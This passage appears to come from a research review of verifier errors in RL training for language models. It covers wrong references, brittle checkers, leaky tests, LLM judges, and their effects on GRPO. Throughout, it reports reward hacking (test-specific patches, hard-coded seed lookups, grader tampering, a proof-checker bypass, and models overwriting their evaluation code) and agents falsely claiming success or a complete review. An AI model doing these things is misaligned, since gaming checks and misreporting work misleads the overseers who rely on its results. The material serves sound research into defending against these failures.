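### Wrong references and broken tasks

A checker repeats any mistakes in the reference it compares attempts with. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, wrong references affected 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 62% of a sample of database-query tasks had annotation errors. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the set of human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, are wrong.

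A task can also require something its description doesn't mention. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, looked for difficult tasks among 6,627 from 54 benchmarks. They kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of trials, used a model to filter these to 307, and gave those to human reviewers. The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One task from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of software repairs, tests for exact identifiers and log messages that the instructions leave out. Another task requires a program in the language Rust but accepts only one interface, so correct programs that organise their functions differently fail.

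*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites two OpenAI audits from 2026 that found similar faults. The first covered 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, rejected correct solutions. The second estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken.

The error rates for hard tasks are high partly because of how the auditors chose the tasks. A task whose grader rejects correct solutions has a low success rate, so it looks difficult. A trainer who selects tasks for their low success rates will also collect broken ones.

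### Correct answers in the wrong form

Rule-based checkers for mathematics extract the final answer, standardize its notation and compare it with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular checkers on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and on one difficult data set only 78%. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60%. Such checkers can fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

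GPT-4o labeled the answers in this test by judging whether each one matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. The test therefore measures the checkers' errors but not errors in the references. Huang and colleagues also found that checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are harder to compare.

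How often a checker rejects a correct answer depends heavily on its settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which reference answers were rewritten without changing their mathematical value. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. The audit also found a rare false positive in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. These rates show how easily a change in form can make the checkers fail, but a model may write the awkward forms less often than the auditor did.

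Another study in the survey examined 226,000 rejected natural responses and found that 38.5% were correct. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that their checkers rejected 14% of correct answers. At that rate, if a policy answers correctly about 80% of the time, the share of its rejected answers that are correct would be similar to 38.5%.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Test suites usually err by passing incorrect programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' measured pass rates dropped, with the largest drops ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts counted. But a program that fails the added tests isn't always wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, in which only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but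 failed the extended ones were wrong.

Rajan measured the problem for real software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and tried to write patches that would pass without solving the issue. It found passing patches for 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On three of these, the only passing patches were the reference fix itself. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49, a patch passed even though its behaviour differed from the reference. Gupta and Joshi report 28.5%, which comes from an earlier version of the study that did not include this check.

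The rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as a wrong patch.

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because two valid fixes can differ on cases the issue doesn't mention. Some patches were plainly designed for the tests. One checked which function had called it and behaved differently inside two particular tests.

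Ordinary agents produce far fewer such patches. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. They came from trajectories that developers had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong fixes. With a second model's review included, the estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%. The same approach found 5.4% wrong fixes in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. No person labelled these cases, and the repositories in the first set were not a random sample.

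Even so, some of the wrong fixes resemble attempt 3 at the February bug. One detected the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a prepared table, and training could reinforce this trick.

### Crashes, timeouts and tampering

An environment failure usually becomes a false negative, because a system that stores only success or failure tends to record a crash as a failure. The evidence is mostly examples. Rajan dropped one of the first 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks because even the reference fix did not pass in the test set-up. Shi and colleagues found four tasks in their version of GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, where the connecting software never triggered the events that the checker was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

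Faulty scripts can also test code that differs from what the agent wrote. In an earlier version of Rajan's audit, a script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest without warning and ran the tests anyway. None of these studies measures how often flaky tests or crashes cause false failures during training, so there is no general rate to compare with those for references and checkers.

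Tampering produces false successes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 13 frontier models using tools exploited script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Agents can sometimes disable even a formal check. On one task in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, Rajan's attacker submitted a mathematical proof containing a custom command that disabled part of the proof checker. No other attack on the test runner or the reward files worked on that benchmark. On 61 scientific tasks, an agent told to defeat the graders, but not to tamper with them, never succeeded.

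The agent's access matters more than an average error rate. An agent with permission to overwrite its test files can turn any failure into a recorded success. Without that permission, it has to find a weakness in the tests.

### Judging models

Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many incorrect outputs, with some exceptions. The table gives rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for mathematics, along with J computed from those rates.

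| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The third row comes from a different set of answers, in which researchers created the wrong ones artificially. It shows that a model can also err mostly by rejecting correct answers.

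False acceptance matters most when the policy is weak. If the language model in the second row checked a policy that solved 10% of its tasks, about 78% of the recorded successes would be false. If the policy solved 80% of its tasks, only 9% would be false. With the rule-based checker, every recorded success would be true in both cases.

Combining a rule-based checker with a model judge limits this exposure. Huang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model recheck only the answers a rule-based checker had rejected. The model recovered 59% of the correct answers among them, but about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong.

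Judge models sometimes accept answers that contain no solution. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Huang and colleagues found that such tricks worked much better on *generative* verifiers, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, than on *discriminative* ones, which output the verdict directly.

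A judge's error rate can also change as the agent improves. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks without running them. Among failed patches for the same tasks, the judges were more likely to accept those written by more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. The reference outcomes came from tests that can be wrong, but the pattern suggests that stronger agents make more convincing mistakes. An error rate measured before training may therefore be too low for the trained agent.

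Adding judges gives less protection against errors than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi report that a panel of nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent votes, because the models often made the same mistakes.

### What agents report about their own work

The easiest way to record an outcome is to accept the agent's own statement that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares such statements with the final state of the environment. A *false success* is a failed attempt in which the agent claims to have succeeded.

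On AppWorld, agents can write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani found that agents claimed success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed attempts that included a claim. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two always wrote "success" on finishing, so their claims contained no information. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure may not hold for current agents.

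On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, eight newer models falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks, 47% on retail tasks and 3% on telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check what has changed, which may discourage false claims, though the domains differ in other ways too. Advani identified claims of success by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully", and these labels agreed with human ones in 91.5% of 200 cases.

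These percentages count only failed attempts, so they do not mean that half of all claims of success are false. The τ²-bench data contain 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. If every real success also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims would be false. That share would rise quickly on harder tasks, where more attempts fail.

An agent can also misreport what it did even when the final result looks fine. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files, such as the code of a payment service or a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted into each model's context, and nothing prevented the agent from reading them. The researchers then checked the tool calls to see which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached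 the agent.

The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Its report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the unread files in 27.5%. The table shows results for four of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
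|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into these categories, but the count of unread files came directly from the logs. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

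Advani measures whether the task succeeded, while Smyth and colleagues measure whether the agent did the work it described. An agent could skip half the files, falsely report that it had reviewed them all, and still find every defect. A check of the final result would then record a success.

### Can a statement sway the judge?

False reports would do more damage if they also misled the judge. Advani found signs of this on τ²-bench. Judges gave higher completion scores to attempts with confident wording, whether or not the attempts had succeeded. Those attempts may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and no combination distinguished false successes from real ones well. The best reached an AUROC of 0.65, which means it ranked a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one 65% of the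 time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two experiments changed what the judge reads and reached apparently opposite results. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to inspect files, query databases and run code. They recorded each judge's majority verdict over three runs, then repeated the evaluation with one added sentence falsely saying that an expert had already concluded the opposite. This sentence overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the data set.

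The judges had often investigated and reached the correct conclusion before deferring to the expert. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then marked the attempt as failed anyway. This pattern accounted for 67% and 75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude judges.

Li instead tested the agents' own final messages. Three judges evaluated patches by 21 agents for 100 SWE-bench tasks, with the agent's message, without it, or with a placebo text. The messages did not detectably produce the predicted increase in acceptance of failed patches (adjusted p = 1.0 for all three judges), though a small increase remains possible.

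| | Brown and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | A false verdict, always opposed to the judge's own | The agent's actual closing message |
| Apparent source | A domain expert | The agent under evaluation |
| Evidence available | The full attempt and tools to check it | The issue and the patch |
| Error measured | Correct verdicts overturned in either direction | Failed patches accepted |

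The results are compatible, because a judge may defer to an expert but discount what an agent says about itself. Brown and colleagues' other tests support this explanation. A note from an expert had more effect than one from another model, and a note's effect roughly halved when it appeared as a message from the agent mid-attempt instead of in the judge's instructions. On four of the five data sets, it was also easier to persuade the judges that correct work had failed than that failed work was correct, and Li's main test could only detect the second kind of error. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, so this difference alone doesn't explain Li's result.

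The effect of closing messages may also depend on the task. A patch contains the agent's work, so a judge can examine it without relying on the closing message. In a customer-service conversation, that message may be the clearest sign that a refund went through. Li's result therefore doesn't show that closing messages are harmless on tasks like those in τ²-bench.

### Errors within a group

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it matters whether the checker's errors on those attempts are independent. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are correct and the checker rejects 14% of correct answers. If the errors are independent, 70% of such groups contain at least one false failure. If the checker always gives all eight answers the same verdict, 14% of the groups consist entirely of false failures and the rest contain none.

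Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this with 24,998 groups of eight solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 when errors are unrelated within groups and 1 when every group is uniform, was 0.53. At that value, eight attempts carry about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones:

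$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \;\approx\; 1.7$$

One explanation is that attempts at the same problem tend to share an answer format. If the reference contains a square root, a checker that can't handle square roots will reject most of the correct attempts. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but close to zero for answers that differed only in how units were written.

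Task difficulty could produce the same correlation even if the errors within each group were independent. Suppose the checker never errs on half the problems and errs on 70% of attempts at each problem in the other half. The correlation across all problems would then be 0.54, even though an error on one attempt at a given problem would not change the chance of an error on the next. Xin points out that the study does not separate these explanations.

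Xin's correlation of 0.53 may also count wrong answers as checker errors. Xin calculated it from the checkers' verdicts without using the study's human labels, and the paper doesn't explain how it distinguished wrong answers from correct ones that the checker rejected. If wrong answers were included, part of the correlation just reflects the model repeatedly failing hard problems. The evidence for clustering is plausible, but the figure is therefore uncertain.

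### What counts as success

A recorded success can be disputed even when the checker works as intended, because the agent may have reached the right result by breaking a rule. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, where between 27% and 78% of recorded successes involved violations such as skipping a required policy check. Whether these are false positives depends on whether the designer wanted only the right final state or also the correct procedure.

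METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Smyth and colleagues note that METR has found more cheating on its hardest tasks, and results on long, hard tasks strongly affect the estimate.

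## What do wrong outcomes do to training?

Wrong outcomes can slow training, keep the policy from learning all it could, or leave it worse than it was at the start. The number of wrong outcomes matters less than whether the errors depend on what the policy does. The easiest case to analyse is a verifier that errs at random.

### The derivation of J

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction ρ₊ of failed attempts and rejects a fraction ρ₋ of successful ones, and nothing else about an attempt affects its chance of a wrong verdict. The average recorded outcome is then ρ₊ for a failed attempt and 1 − ρ₋ for a successful one. One formula covers both cases:

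$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] \;=\; \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r^* \;=\; \rho_+ + J\,r^*$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They warn that real verifiers can violate the proposition's assumption, for example when a stock phrase makes a judge more lenient.

Subtracting the group mean removes ρ₊, because ρ₊ is the same for every attempt. The remaining signal is, on average, J times the signal from an accurate verifier. The random scatter does not shrink with J, so halving J roughly quadruples the number of attempts training needs for an equally precise gradient.

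At the February bug, the verifier rejected one of the two successful attempts and accepted one of the two failed ones. Both error rates are one half, so J is zero in this group. Multiplying each recorded advantage by the true one and adding up the results gives

$$(+1)(+1) + (-1)(+1) + (+1)(-1) + (-1)(-1) \;=\; 0$$

This inner product is zero whenever a group's own error rates give a J of zero, and the recorded advantages then contain no information about which attempts succeeded. In a group of four, this can happen by chance even if the verifier is usually right, but other groups would then outweigh the bad one.

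GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the recorded outcomes, σ̃. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the average advantage of a correct attempt exceed that of a wrong one by J/σ̃, so false positives and false negatives at the same rate can shrink the gap by different amounts. On a task where 5% of attempts succeed, and with large groups, the gap is 4.6 if the records are accurate. If the verifier rejects 30% of correct attempts, the gap falls to 3.8. If it accepts 30% of wrong attempts, the gap falls to 1.5, even though J is 0.7 in both cases, because most attempts fail and the verifier records 30% of those failures as successes. On a task where 95% of attempts succeed, false negatives do more harm.

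### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad and colleagues model how the share of wrong answers to one question changes during training. If J is positive, the share shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, it drifts randomly, and if J is negative, it grows until every answer is wrong. Random errors that leave J positive can therefore delay learning for a long time, but they don't change where it ends. After t updates, the share of wrong answers is eventually proportional to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only to 1/t if it sometimes does.

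To test this, Gupta and Joshi trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems and added random errors to the test results. Validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. At a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The formula predicts this order for a model that usually fails. Both scores were also below the error-free score, so delayed learning means lower accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

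When training penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, random errors in the outcomes weaken the reward but not the penalty. The policy can then settle closer to the reference model than it would with correct outcomes, and longer training does not recover the lost performance.

Some models nevertheless tolerate very high error rates. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions counted as right and every right answer as wrong. Gupta and Joshi give the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. With 40% of the questions flipped (J = 0.2), the model's score rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With half the questions flipped (J = 0), the model did not learn.

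But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% of the questions flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning. The damage also depends on whether the errors affect whole groups or single attempts. In work by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping 10% of individual outcomes lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Uniform groups may explain part of this difference. If all eight attempts in a group fail, flipping the whole group still leaves identical outcomes, so there is nothing to compare. Flipping each outcome with a probability of 10% puts at least one false success into 57% of such groups, and GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage.

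*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports the largest losses from random errors, up to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that its set-up used a fixed number of passes over the data and a drift penalty, but no clipping. In a short test, adding clipping recovered about six points, so the errors alone do not account for the whole loss.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

J is much less informative when the errors depend on what the policy writes. In the invented figures for step 4 of the February bug, the faulty test rejected 20% of real fixes and accepted every hard-coded answer. Failures made up 70% of all attempts and hard-coded answers made up 20%, so the false-positive rate was 29% and J was 0.51. The table compares the gradients in that example with those from a verifier that makes random errors at the same rates.

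| Edit in step 4 | True outcomes | Random errors, J = 0.51 | The faulty test, J = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | +0.210 | +0.108 | +0.108 |
| Hard-coded answer | −0.060 | −0.031 | +0.112 |
| Wrong edit | −0.150 | −0.077 | −0.220 |

Random errors shrink all three gradients by the same factor. The faulty test has the same J as the random errors and produces the same gradient for the real fix, but it reverses the sign of the gradient for the hard-coded answer. Its J also falls as training continues, because hard-coded answers make up a growing share of the failures. Once that share passes 80%, J is negative and training makes the real fix less likely.

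Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their models had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so a program could always determine the true outcome. They built one error at a time into the checker and trained two models with DAPO for 500 updates. The table shows true accuracy on new problems in per cent.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
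|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects answers with a common equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

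Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. False positives that the models could trigger did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every attempt counted as a success by about update 50. That left nothing to compare within each group, so learning plateaued.

The difference between the two trigger words comes from the behaviour that each brings with it. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a program and then invented its output, so it unlearned the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

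$$C(t) \;=\; \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage computed from true outcomes. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then trained OLMo many more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True success after training |
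|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but their training runs ended differently. "Reason step by" was common enough at the start for training to reinforce it, and the run collapsed, with the model repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and faded as the model learned to answer correctly, and that run did about as well as training with a perfect checker.

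A policy can therefore exploit a checker's error only if it sometimes writes the text that triggers the error. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty checker did it no harm. The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" was falsely marked as a success only half of the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. A plausible explanation is that a correct answer is always rewarded, so it earns more on average than a trick that works half of the time, but no more than one that always works.

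The checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the model. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but both models did worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

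Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because a policy can learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every correct answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept answering in English but repeated words until the language detector no longer recognised the text as English. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All of these experiments used one simple task and artificial errors.

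Natural verifiers can cause the same collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to reward stock openings. A policy trained against it reached the point where 94.26% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### A leaky test suite that training did not exploit

Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives that occur naturally in MBPP, a set of programming problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model in two versions that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. The *leaky* version used the original tests, about three per problem. The *hardened* version replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Both versions used the same 250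 problems, the same five random seeds, 400 updates and groups of eight attempts.

Zhang preregistered the design and success criterion of the main comparison. To meet the criterion, the leaky version had to score less than 1.5 points below the other version on 292 new problems. The generated tests scored both versions.

During training, the leaky version earned 8.37 points more reward than the hardened one. On the new problems, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The extra reward therefore did not reflect greater ability, but it did no detectable harm either.

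Both versions gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval problems. The upper limit for the harm, 0.75 points, would be about a third of the average gain. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but it can't show that false rewards leave learning unaffected.

Zhang also checked how many of the false rewards went to wrong code. In the leaky runs, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the generated tests. An audit, with a person ruling on the criteria for each problem, confirmed that 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few problems. Many of the other programs failed for reasons unrelated to real bugs, such as a generated test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input. Part of the 8.37-point gap therefore reflects faults in the stricter tests. The confirmed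 share began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang revised the rules, but these revisions could only lower it. Repeating the experiment gave confirmed shares of 45.37% with a DeepSeek model and 62.78% with a Llama model, though the Llama audit was the least thorough.

Zhang concludes that these false rewards went to mistakes the model already made, and that training did not teach it to write wrong programs that pass. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the noise. Of 11 recurring errors that Zhang picked, 9 were at least as common in untrained models' programs that passed the leaky tests as they were after training. The model also didn't settle on one way of passing the tests, since all 55 confirmed wrong programs for the most frequent error were different.

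The way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain why the errors did not spread. A wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one in its group, so nothing favours the wrong one. In the February bug, by contrast, the hard-coded answer always passed while the real fix sometimes failed. Errors can still spread when rewards are equal, however. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A wrong program that always passes could therefore displace correct ones on a problem where it starts out more common. This could have happened in Zhang's experiment, because in 11.9% of the groups with any recorded success, all the recorded successes were false.

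Contrary to what this would predict, the share of groups with only false successes did not rise when Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models again for longer, with 800 updates and three seeds each. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

The average may also hide some harm. The hardened Qwen model finished 1.60 points ahead on 47 new problems whose original tests were leaky, and 0.03 points ahead on the other 81 new MBPP problems. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the DeepSeek model showed a difference of 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

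All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim beyond this scale. The models write short functions without access to the tests. A stronger model might find tricks that these could not, and an agent that can read the test files would find them more easily.

### Errors that slowly erode accuracy

Wrong reference answers are another error that the policy can't cause, because the reference is fixed before the policy answers. They can still do harm if they match mistakes that the model tends to make, because training then rewards those mistakes. If no attempt matches a wrong reference, every attempt counts as a failure and GRPO learns nothing from it. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references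 were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Natural false negatives have a similar but smaller effect. In another study in the survey, a rule-based checker slowed early learning. The model finished at 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a second model restored the correct answers the checker had rejected.

### When the model supplies its own answers

Some methods use no reference answer. The model answers a question several times, and each answer that agrees with the majority counts as a success. In work that Gupta and Joshi cite, training this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9 to 40.2.

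Early in that training, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When most answers are wrong, rewards can be highly accurate and still be useless for training. Suppose two of eight answers agree on a wrong number and the other six are all different and also wrong. The method marks the two as correct and the six as wrong, so 75% of its verdicts are right, but it reinforces only wrong answers.

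Training then makes the answers more alike. If all eight answers in the example converge on the same wrong number, all eight are wrongly counted as successes. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates while the recorded reward kept rising. The same study tested several rewards derived from the model itself. With large sets of training problems, all of them eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings.

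The average score may not reveal the damage from wrong outcomes. Majority voting makes the model give the correct answer more reliably if that answer is already the most common one, but removes it if it is in the minority. In one analysis, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

How well majority voting works also depends on how good the model already is at the subject. According to *Mirage or Method?*, majority voting brought Qwen2.5-7B to 69.4 on MATH-500, but it did not match training on true outcomes and carried over poorly to logic puzzles.

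### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, a paper by Shao and colleagues covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards are unrelated to the answers, so J is zero and the model should learn nothing from them. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

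Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they argue amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Clipping usually stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. A token already at 90% can never reach that limit, but a rare one easily can. Random updates in both directions may therefore not cancel out. The policy then drifts towards what it already tends to do, which improves accuracy if those habits are good.

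*Reasoning or Memorization?*, by Wu and colleagues, instead suggests that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third paper, by Chen and colleagues, calculates that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. It also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family, and points to the strength of the model as the explanation. *Mirage or Method?* likewise argues that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since random rewards also helped on some logic tasks where the models were already strong.

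These studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open. The dispute matters for any claim that a poor verifier is good enough, because an improvement may come from the model's existing behavior rather than from the verifier's rewards. A comparison run with random rewards can test for this. Lv and colleagues' results pass a similar check, because their Qwen model stopped learning when half the questions were flipped.

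### The missing experiments on agents

Gupta and Joshi searched for work up to September 2026 and found no study of how verifier errors affect agents trained on long tasks. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The evidence on agents comes from audits of the tests and graders, which measure the errors but not what a policy learns from them.

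The closest experiments let a model overwrite the code that evaluates it. In one, Phi-4-mini's early attempts to cheat failed and it stopped trying for a while, but it later found a way that worked. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Six models were then fine-tuned on recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 updates, and their true success rate collapsed.

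Even when J is high, most recorded successes can be false if true successes are rare, as they often are on long tasks. If an agent solves 2% of its tasks, and the tests accept every correct solution but also 5% of its failures, J is 0.95, yet 71% of the recorded successes are false. Training on those failures only adds noise if they have nothing in common, but if they share a trick, most of the positive reward goes to that trick.

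In an audit of software repairs, Rajan called for a direct comparison between a model trained on tasks with faulty tests and one trained on the same tasks with corrected tests, using equal computation. Zhang ran one for short functions. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes no such comparison for the repairs Rajan audited, where an agent works through many steps and can often run the tests itself.

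## How can outcomes be checked before a model learns from them?

Wrong verdicts do the most harm when the policy can learn to cause them, so developers would like to find a verifier's weak points before training starts. They can also send doubtful verdicts to a second check or adjust the training updates for known error rates. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested almost all such remedies against only one kind of error. Seven studies in their survey, and no more, tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

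### Auditing the verifier

One way to audit tests with little compute is to run them on programs sampled from the untrained model. Before the leaky-test experiment on MBPP, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each model and ran them against both the original tests and the much larger generated set. A task's *leakiness* was the share of programs that failed the generated tests among those that passed the original ones.

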